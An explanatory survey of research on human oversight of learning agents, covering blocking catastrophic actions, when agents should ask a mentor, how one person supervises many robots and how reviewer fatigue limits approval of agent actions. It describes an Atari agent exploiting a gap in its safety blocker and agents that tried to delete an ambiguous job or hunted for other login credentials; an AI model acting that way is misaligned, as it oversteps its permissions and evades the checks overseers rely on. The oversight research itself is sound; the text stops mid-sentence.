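In an early experiment, described in *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch every step and block any catastrophic action before it took effect. They called an action catastrophic if the overseer considered it unacceptable in any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

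The method has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action. The person either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty for a blocked action.
2. A program records each state, the proposed action and the person's decision.
3. The researchers train a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to avoid misses, at the price of some needless blocks.
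4. The Blocker replaces the person and oversees the agent from then on.

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for four to four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

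Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but the researchers wanted none.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain points by dying. A death at the right moment sends it back to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. Trial and error therefore favoured any kind of death that the Blocker failed to recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent found one after 16 million frames. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again.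 The death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level, so a few errors in the human labels had probably led to many of the deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether large penalties alone, without blocking, would prevent catastrophes. The agents never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. An agent that avoids a danger stops encountering it and can forget to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. A good record over the last thousand games is therefore weak evidence that the Blocker can safely be switched off.

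### From four hours to more than a year

The human time that the method takes is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one turned up in every 166 observations. That makes about 4.4 hours.

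The agent in Pong was a beginner that kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, or about 330 eight-hour working days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ledges are spread over many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee it.

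A person therefore has to oversee a safer agent for longer. The job also gets harder, which the formula doesn't account for. People got worse at noticing skips as they watched Mackworth's clock, even though about one step in a hundred was a skip, and nobody knows how many catastrophes a person would catch at a rate of one in 100,000.

The games were also easier to oversee than many real tasks, because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. In driving, by contrast, braking just before a collision may be too late.

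They suggested several ways to save the person's time. An agent could seek out dangers early, under supervision, so that examples of them accumulate quickly. The person could also take a break while the agent stays in familiar territory and return when it is about to enter a new room. But a program that decides when to call her must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. If the task can wait, the program could block any action that leads somewhere new and send that action to her to judge later.

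Other researchers tried to automate more of the overseer's work. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and a policy learned from human demonstrations takes over. The same paper credits Saunders and colleagues with training agents without a single catastrophe, but they achieved this in only two of their three games. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems in which people correct a robot still require them to watch it, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's own program learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to give control back, with a person as backup.

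### A mentor and a chance of disaster at every step

Plaut and colleagues studied mathematically how often an agent has to ask in general, which none of these experiments shows. At each step, their agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what she would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of surviving the run. The agent never sees these chances. This is realistic, because a driver who gets through a junction safely doesn't learn whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

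Let $m_t$ be the chance that the mentor's action would avoid catastrophe at step $t$, and $a_t$ the chance for the agent's action. Over $T$ steps, the regret is

$$R = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_t.$$

If the mentor's actions would give the agent a 99% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake and the agent's own actions give it a 90% chance, the regret is about 0.095. If the agent's own actions give it a 98% chance, the regret is about 0.01.

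Plaut and colleagues want the share of steps at which the agent asks to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. They also want its total regret, not just its average regret, to approach zero. A longer run can have lower total regret because the agent follows stricter rules from the beginning, not because the risk shrinks as it goes along.

### Why no agent can promise both in every world

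Their negative theorem shows that this cannot be guaranteed in general. If the fraction of the time that an agent asks for help shrinks to zero, there are worlds in which its regret grows without limit and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, even if the mentor would never cause one.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues construct a world in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1 and there are two actions. They divide the range into many equal sections and, in effect, toss a coin for each to decide which action is safe there, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. The other action has a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges.

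If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and about half its guesses are wrong. But if there are too few sections, the agent can ask about them all, and if there are too many, each is too narrow for the risk to rise much, so a wrong guess does almost no harm. Plaut and colleagues therefore use $\sqrt{QT}$ sections, where $Q$ is the expected number of questions. The regret is then proportional to $\sqrt{T/Q}$, which grows without bound if the share of questions, $Q/T$, goes to zero.

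For example, an agent might ask 10,000 questions in a run of a million steps, or 1% of the time. The run has 100,000 sections, and at least 90% of them never get a question. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and if the risk rises as steeply as the proof allows, one wrong guess in 400,000 is fatal on average. The agent has about a 32% chance of surviving this run and about a 2% chance of surviving a run of 100 million steps with 100,000 questions (0.1%), while the mentor would be certain to survive both.

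This is a worst case, and the dangers in real office corridors are rarely random. The theorem shows that a designer who promises both safety and few questions must be assuming something about the task. It doesn't show that an agent that asks rarely will fail at any particular task.

### When it is safe to ask less and less

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can have both if two assumptions hold.

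The first is *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If a doctor can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, she can probably ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. Using the mentor's answer from one situation in another adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two, for some constant $L$. If the danger began abruptly at 3 mm, the two spots would not count as similar, however close their sizes.

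The coin-toss world satisfies this assumption, so similarity alone is not enough. The mentor must also follow a fairly simple policy. One way to measure simplicity is the *VC dimension* of a class of policies, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. Suppose a mentor lets a robot drive up ramps below some slope and makes it turn back at steeper ones. For any one ramp, some of these policies accept it and others reject it. For two ramps, no such policy rejects the gentler one and accepts the steeper one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the coin-toss world, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows with the length of the run.

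The agent has to know the class of policies, but not which policy in it the mentor follows. If the proof relies on the VC dimension, the situations must also be partly random, so that they can't always be the ones the agent finds hardest. This condition isn't needed if the proof uses the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity.

The agent gives every candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor at a few random steps and lowers the weight of policies that would have chosen a different action. The weights determine which action it proposes in a new situation. Before acting, the agent looks for the most similar earlier query in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the new situation is too different from that query, the agent asks the mentor.

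Suppose the mentor has told the robot to drive up ramps of 2 and 5 degrees and to turn back at 12 degrees, and the threshold is 1 degree (invented figures).

| Slope | Proposed action | Nearest query with that answer | Distance | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4° | drive | 5° | 0.4° | drives |
| 8° | drive | 5° | 3° | asks |
| 11.5° | turn back | 12° | 0.5° | turns back |
| 11.5° | drive | 5° | 6.5° | asks |

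The last row shows why the answers have to match. The slope is close to one the robot has asked about, but the mentor said to turn back on that earlier slope, and that answer is no evidence that driving is safe.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. If the risk rises by at most 0.01 per degree, a wrong action based on an answer from within 1 degree adds at most 0.01, and twenty of them add at most 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1 degrees, twenty would add at most 0.02, but the robot would ask more often. For longer runs, Plaut and colleagues lower the threshold fast enough to outweigh the growing number of wrong actions, but slowly enough that the share of steps on which the agent asks still falls to zero.

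A check like this might have helped in Road Runner. The top corner of the screen looked unlike most other positions, so an agent that asks in unfamiliar states would probably have called the overseer there.

### When one wrong turn changes everything after it

The agent's only goal in that model was to avoid catastrophe, but a delivery robot also has parcels to deliver, and its actions determine where it goes next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) extended the result to such cases in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their simplest example, one action leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other leads to "Hell", where it is low forever.

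Some earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell is acting optimally, since no other action there would earn more. The extension instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows her own path. If she goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is almost all the reward available in the run.

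The same rule of asking in unfamiliar states also works here. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate at which it asks questions approaches zero, even though it never restarts and may never see the same state twice. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues split the agent's shortfall in reward into how much worse its states are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in those states. An agent that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every world of the earlier kind can't drift far from the mentor's path, which limits both parts. To their knowledge, nobody had proved such a result for an unlimited number of states.

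However, the share of questions may fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the limit on the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The resulting shares below leave out constant factors, which could be large.

| Numbers describing a state | Questions in a million steps | Questions in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 42% | 27% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The agent may have to ask often because it must cover the space of possible states with answers, and this space grows enormously with each number added to the description of a state. The Pac-Man learners used seven such numbers, called features. If an agent asked at 42% of a million steps and each answer took two seconds, a mentor would be busy for about 234 hours. These figures are upper limits, and an agent that keeps to a small part of the space might ask far less. The researchers expect that starting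 with recorded examples could also reduce the number of questions considerably.

They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is still unsolved. For example, an agent that mistakes a glass door for an open corridor won't ask about it.

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a less demanding version of the problem, in which systems built on language models sort incoming queries into categories. For each query, the system either calls a costly expert or guesses, and it gets no feedback on its guesses.

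### Why did unfamiliarity do badly in Pac-Man?

Amir and colleagues found that asking in unfamiliar states worked badly in their joint method, and they expected it to be more useful when irreversible mistakes are rare. Plaut and colleagues recommend asking in unfamiliar states when such mistakes are possible. The two views are compatible because a question serves a different purpose in each case.

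A Pac-Man learner needs to improve as much as possible from a fixed amount of advice, so asking about a new but harmless corridor wastes the teacher's time. The learner is also allowed to die, and each death improves its Q-values, which gradually show which states are important. An agent that must never die can't learn which states matter this way. Any new state might be fatal until someone tells it otherwise, so it has to ask, even though most of its questions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

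The two methods also define familiarity differently. In Pac-Man, every state the learner had visited counted as familiar. For Plaut and colleagues, a state is familiar only if the mentor has approved the same action in a nearby state. This definition is closer to Ilhan and colleagues' advice novelty.

### A mentor who always answers

The mentor in these proofs answers every question before the agent has to act and always follows the same policy. People who approve an agent's commands become less careful as a session goes on, so a real mentor's policy would probably change as she answers more questions.

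The guarantees also compare the agent only with its mentor, so they don't protect against the mentor's own errors. If each of her actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that copies her perfectly for a million steps avoids catastrophe only 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, perhaps nobody should use the system.

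A careless answer can also do harm long after the mentor gives it, because the agent stores it and relies on it in similar states. If she mistakenly tells the robot to drive up a ramp of 12.5 degrees, the distance check will let it drive up any ramp between 11.5 and 13.5 degrees without asking. Later random questions may lower the weight of policies that propose driving up such ramps, but the wrong answer stays in the robot's memory.

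## How should one person's attention be shared among several agents?

In Plaut and colleagues' proofs, the mentor supervises a single agent, but in practice one person often supervises several. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots or self-driving cars call on remote human helpers. An agent can call while the person is busy with another one, and someone then has to decide which agent waits.

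### How many robots can one person run?

Suppose a delivery robot works well by itself for 50 seconds after each instruction, and a person needs 10 seconds to give it the next one. The 50 seconds are its *neglect time* and the 10 seconds its *interaction time*. While the first robot works, she can instruct five others for 10 seconds each and return just as it needs her again, so she can run six. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number *fan-out* and estimate it as

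$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

The extra robot is the one she is instructing. It counts in full only if it keeps working while she instructs it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers it. If it stands still, only five of the six robots are working at any moment.

The person could also run one robot and spend 50 seconds of every minute on something else. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats a second robot as one possible use of that free time.

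Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the fan-out from 6 to 11 in this example. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A robot that drives at half speed takes longer to run into trouble, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to deliver its parcel. If there are only two parcels to deliver, a third robot is useless however little attention it needs.

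### Racing robots through a maze

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one person could keep busy. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. They gave each person 18 robots, far more than anyone could manage, and counted how many were moving on average.

| Type of robot | Standard maze | Fewer obstacles | Standard maze, smaller display |
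|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Fan-out therefore depends on the robot, the task and the display. The smaller display forced people to scroll, which reduced the number of planning robots they could manage by about a fifth.

Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it made progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early, and they set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots to reach distant ones. These robots could not crash, so people would probably trust real ones even less.

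Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next and giving the command. The first two steps probably take longer with more robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed down the bouncing robots, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, but the calculated effort per interaction also rose, from 2.53 to 3.51. A person with six robots may therefore need more than the 10 seconds she needed with one.

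### Queues and lost awareness

The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time, but real robots may need it at the same time. Suppose the 50 and 10 seconds are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly (exponentially, as in a standard queueing model). If there are six robots and each stands still until the person has finished helping it, about four are working on average, instead of five. Each robot that needs help waits an average of about 14 seconds before the person starts helping it, although she is idle 19% of the time.

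Besides waiting in this queue, a robot loses time while the person works out what has happened. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of slides for a systems engineering course, distinguishes three waits: for the interaction, in the queue, and for the operator to become aware of a new situation. If regaining awareness takes 10 seconds per call, the interaction time in the example doubles to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5, even without a queue.

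Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67% once they included waiting times, mainly because of lost awareness. Lost awareness still reduced the predicted number by 36% in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions, which should have shortened the queue and the interactions. If the fan-out were six, a 67% reduction would leave about two drones per operator, and a 36% reduction would leave about four. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore limits how many machines a person can supervise, as well as how well she handles one that fails.

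### Which robot should get help first?

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, looked for a better rule than helping whichever robot is stuck and picking one at random if there are several. Their robots travel through a series of waypoints. At each step a robot may move on, stay where it is or get stuck, with probabilities that depend on its location and on whether a human operator is driving it. A stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps, and each step carries a larger penalty while it is stuck.

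Finding the best assignment by considering every combination of robot states becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a *restless bandit*. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines and can play only a few at a time. The machines are "restless" because they keep changing while nobody plays them, as robots do while nobody helps them.

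The *Whittle index* of a robot's state is the hypothetical penalty per minute of an operator's time at which helping the robot and leaving it alone are equally good. Operators help the robots whose current states have the highest positive indices. A computer can work out each robot's indices separately, so adding a robot adds only its own calculation. The method requires that raising the penalty never makes help worthwhile in a state where it was not worthwhile before. This held in at least 94% of the random problems that Dahiya and colleagues checked.

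Suppose robot A loses 4 points per minute while it is stuck and takes an average of ten minutes to free. Robot B loses 3 points per minute and takes one minute to free. A rule based only on the immediate benefit of helping, as if the operator could switch between robots at any time, picks A because A loses more per minute. B then waits ten minutes and loses 30 points. If the operator frees B first, A waits one extra minute and loses 4 points. The Whittle index favours B because it counts each minute of attention against helping a robot, and A needs ten.

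In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the cost of the index method was at most 1.13 times the optimum. With larger fleets the optimum was too hard to compute, but the method did better than all the alternatives. Helping only stuck robots did worst. In these simulations a robot never got stuck while an operator was driving it, so helping one before it failed was often worthwhile.

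Dahiya and colleagues assume that the designer knows every robot's chance of success at every waypoint, with and without help. A designer could estimate these chances from records of past trips. They also let an operator switch robots at every step without penalty, although people need time to understand each robot's situation. A good rule for people would therefore keep an operator with a robot a little longer than the index rule does.

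### When one correction teaches the whole fleet

Dahiya and colleagues' robots don't learn, so help benefits only the robot that receives it. In Fleet-DAgger, the robots share one policy and train it on every human correction, so steering one robot around a new obstacle may teach a hundred others to do the same. For the same reason, it can make sense to leave one robot stuck and teach another that is still moving.

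Hoque and colleagues measure success by *return on human effort*, the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}},$$

where $N$ is the number of robots and $M$ the number of people. The 1 only prevents division by zero. The measure is roughly the average reward per robot divided by the average time each person spends helping. Suppose 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks, which is 20 each, and ten people help for 500 steps each. With time counted in hundreds of steps, the return is about 20 / 5 = 4.

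One method gives each robot a priority. Robots that have failed and need a reset come first, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those at risk of failing. At the start of training, however, people ignore the failed robots and steer the others, because the early policy is so poor that a reset robot would soon fail again, while steering provides examples to learn from. Once someone starts steering a robot, they stay with it for at least a few steps, which prevents constant switching.

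Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robot hand. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high as with other rules. In the walking tasks, more supervisors led to more successes, but the return was highest with ten. A single supervisor was constantly resetting robots and could not keep up with the failures.

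Robots trained with the new method didn't always learn more, though. After training, the researchers ran each fleet for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors only reset failed robots. Robots that had received help at random, for about the same total time, turned the cube successfully 7,360 times, compared with 6,033 for those trained with the new method. In the two-legged task, the new method was slightly ahead, by 771 successes to 746, but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Much of the new method's advantage during training therefore probably came from helping the right robots at the time, rather than from teaching them better.

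The advantage was also small when two of the researchers supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which left the robots uncertain which push to copy. The robots then received high priority for human attention even though any of the pushes would have worked. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people are perfectly aware of every robot and can switch between them instantly, but lost awareness was the main source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's predictions.

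### Search, work or ask

A stuck robot can only wait, but an AI agent that lacks information has other options. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers a manager with several agents that each handle one purchase. If an agent doesn't know the longest delivery time she would accept, it can ask her, search earlier orders for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating each supplier's total price.

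In each period, an agent can either search once or complete one unit of work. The manager is free with probability $a$ in each period, and when she is free she answers at most one question. An agent that has sent a question can keep working or searching while it waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the answer, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next search succeeds with probability

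$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the first $k$ searches all fail, either because the answer is missing or because the agent overlooked it each time. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of success falls from 0.30 on the first search to 0.21 on the second and 0.14 on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is missing.

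Suppose an agent has finished its other work, has sent its question and finds the manager busy. It should search again only if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ the cost of her time for an answer, and $w$ the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. If $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent should give up after five failures.

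### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with plenty to do might seem to have less reason to bother the manager, but the opposite can be true. Suppose that a single search settles whether the answer is in the records, that the chance of this is 50%, and that the manager is free half the time. A question, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The expected total costs are then:

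| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if she is busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search for an answer before asking the manager, because searching takes no time away from its work. An agent with a unit of work left has to delay that work to search. If it asks at once and the manager is free, it can work while she answers and finish a period earlier. However, the chance that she has to answer a question then rises from 50% to 75%.

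The difference in cost is small, and with these values the best first step changes only if the chance of finding the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. The effect on the manager is more general. In at least 88% of the settings examined with repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers she had to give. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using her attention badly.

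### Why the best order depends on every task

Dahiya and colleagues' method gives each robot a score based only on its own state. In the model with searching agents, no score of this kind can always pick the right question to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves this with three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
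| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always free, and no task has other work left. With only A and B, she should answer A first while B's agent searches, at an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.135 for the other order. When C joins them, she should answer B first, at a cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65.

A and B are unchanged, but C now certainly needs the manager. If she answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and there is a 90% chance that two tasks will still need her. If she answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, and that chance is 25%. Any fixed scores for A and B would rank them in the same order as before.

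### A price for each pair of tasks

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, but one or two tasks are manageable. The *Pairwise Coordination Policy* first calculates $V_i$, the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it had a manager to itself. Then it calculates $V_{ij}$, the lowest cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ if they share one manager. The difference

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

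is the price of sharing her attention between the two. Suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for her, she is free half the time, and a period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other. She answers the urgent question first, and the other waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

The policy estimates the total future cost by adding the cost of each task on its own and the extra cost from each pair of tasks. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed any more, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

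The researchers tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above in the worst case. The cost was 18% lower on average than if agents never searched and the manager answered the most urgent question first, 31% lower than if she answered in random order, and 29% lower than if every agent finished its other work, searched once and then asked.

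Most of this gain remains without the pairwise prices. A simpler version that ignores them and plans each task as if it had its own manager averaged 1.24% above the optimum, though it was 21% above in the worst case. The prices matter more when more agents compete for the same person's attention. In a separate set of simulations, they reduced the cost by an average of 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Someone who runs three or four agents could therefore do nearly as well without the prices if each agent chose sensibly between searching, working and asking.

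### A test with language-model agents

Agents built on a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, also carried out purchases in groups of four. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within an unstated time limit. A search returned six documents, including outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases, and the results included the right limit only if the search succeeded. A program played the manager and always gave the correct answer. The table shows the average cost over ten groups in each setting.

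| Manager free | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each task planned alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows the effect of the prices. A search succeeds with probability 0.24. If an agent is doing nothing but waiting, a successful search saves it an answer worth 0.5 and an average delay of four periods, worth 4. The search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5, so an agent planned separately never searches. But if another agent is also waiting for the manager, a successful search saves that agent four periods as well. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than its cost, so the agent should search. Under the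 pairwise policy, the manager received an average of three questions per group instead of four.

Ten groups are too few to measure this saving reliably. It averaged 11.2% per group in the last setting, with a standard deviation of 27.2%, mostly because of chance differences in when the manager was free. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents without the right limit. This shows that language-model agents can follow such a policy on clearly written documents, but real records may be ambiguous enough for an agent to accept the wrong answer.

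### Wrong answers, wrong estimates and a tired manager

The model assumes that every answer is correct. In the earlier example, the agent with one unit of work left had an expected cost of 3.55 if it asked at once and 3.60 if it searched first. Suppose a wrong answer from the manager causes rework that costs 10, while the records are always right. The agent gets an answer from her 75% of the time if it asks at once and 50% of the time if it searches first, so her errors add more to the expected cost of asking at once. If more than 2% of her answers are wrong, the agent should search first. Records can be wrong too, and an outdated delivery limit would strengthen the case for asking.

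The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the manager is free. The researchers gave it wrong values in 144 of the synthetic cases, for instance by halving the chance that the records contain the answer. Its average cost was then at most 0.74% above the optimum, but the worst single case was about 10% above. It did worst when the estimate of how often the manager was free was too low, and the simpler version that ignores prices then did better. A cautious designer who assumes that people are busier than they are could therefore lose the benefit of using prices.

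Fatigue is harder to include. The simulated manager is as likely to be free, and answers as well, after fifty questions as after one. If each question makes a person's next answers slower or less careful, it harms every agent that asks later, and the pairwise penalty doesn't include this harm. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests that the harm could be considerable. A designer could increase the penalty for asking as the day goes on, so that agents search more when the manager is tired, but would need to measure how quickly her answers get worse.

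The model also assigns the same burden to a question whether or not the manager has just answered one about the same purchase. Olsen and Wood's participants had to recall what each robot was doing whenever they switched to it, and a manager who switches between purchases must similarly recall where each one stands. The researchers point out that people often answer several questions in one sitting. An agent might therefore do better to have its question ready for the next sitting than to send it as soon as it arises.

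## When should a language-model agent stop for approval or clarification?

The purchasing agents had to ask because they lacked a fact, but other agents stop because they need permission. An agent asks for *approval* to find out whether it may take a particular action, and for *clarification* to find out what the person wants. Asking for approval can prevent a harmful step towards the right goal, while asking for clarification can keep the agent from doing the wrong task.

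Two incidents from Anthropic's internal log show the difference between asking for clarification and asking for approval. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. Asking "which job?" would have resolved the ambiguity. In the other, an agent that had no access to a system began searching for other login credentials. A request for approval would have let the user refuse the search, while a clarifying question would not have helped because her goal was already clear.

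In most of the robot and Pac-Man experiments, a person's answer also trained the learner. An answer to a language-model agent usually stays in the conversation and affects only the current task. The underlying model doesn't change, so the agent may ask the same question tomorrow. The answer lasts longer if the user saves it as a rule or note for later sessions, or if the developer trains the model on such exchanges. A question is worth more when its answer lasts, just as the robot at the fork gained more from an answer it could use on 20 trips.

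### Why reviewing every action can be less safe

A cautious designer might send every action to a person for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can backfire, because each request tires the person who has to judge the next one. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier research and applies it to agents' actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After $C$ reviews, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

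$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \max(0,\, \ell - C)\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of actions she has reviewed.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands in a day, and ten of them are dangerous. A program called a *guard* scores each command for risk, sends the riskiest to a human reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer can check 20 commands before she starts to tire, and the dangerous ones reach her at random times.

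| Commands sent to her | Dangerous ones among them | Her average reliability | Dangerous, never sent | Dangerous, sent but missed | Total that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 10 | 73% | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 52% | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Safety is highest when the reviewer checks 40 of the 100 commands. Checking all 100 is less safe than checking only 20, because at 100 she approves almost half of the dangerous commands.

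The same model shows when one more request is worthwhile. While the reviewer is tired but still above the 20% floor, an extra review lowers her reliability by 2 points for every dangerous command that follows. If $m$ dangerous commands are still to come, and the extra command has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, it is worth sending only if

$$p \times r > 0.02\,m.$$

When five dangerous commands are still to come and reliability is 80%, the guard should send the extra command only if it has more than a 12.5% chance of being dangerous.

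Fatigue also complicates the *review share*, a natural measure of how much supervision an agent needs. It is the share of actions that a person must review for the system to reach a given level of reliability. If the reviewer in the example never tired, she could stop nine of the ten dangerous commands by reviewing 40% of actions. Because she does tire, no share is large enough. She is already missing some dangerous commands by the time the guard has sent her nine, and her average reliability is below 90% once it has sent all ten. If a review share is measured with a tireless simulated reviewer, a real reviewer may therefore be unable to reach the same reliability.

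### How much of this did Turan measure?

Turan tested the model on a list of 125 actions by coding agents, weighted towards hard cases. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. The guard scored each action from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest.

The guard's scores were real measurements, and they were poor. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to flag nearly every safe one as well. With a perfect reviewer, and with the penalties Turan had chosen for each kind of error, the cheapest policy was to send her almost everything. Sending everything stopped being best once the simulated reviewer could tire:

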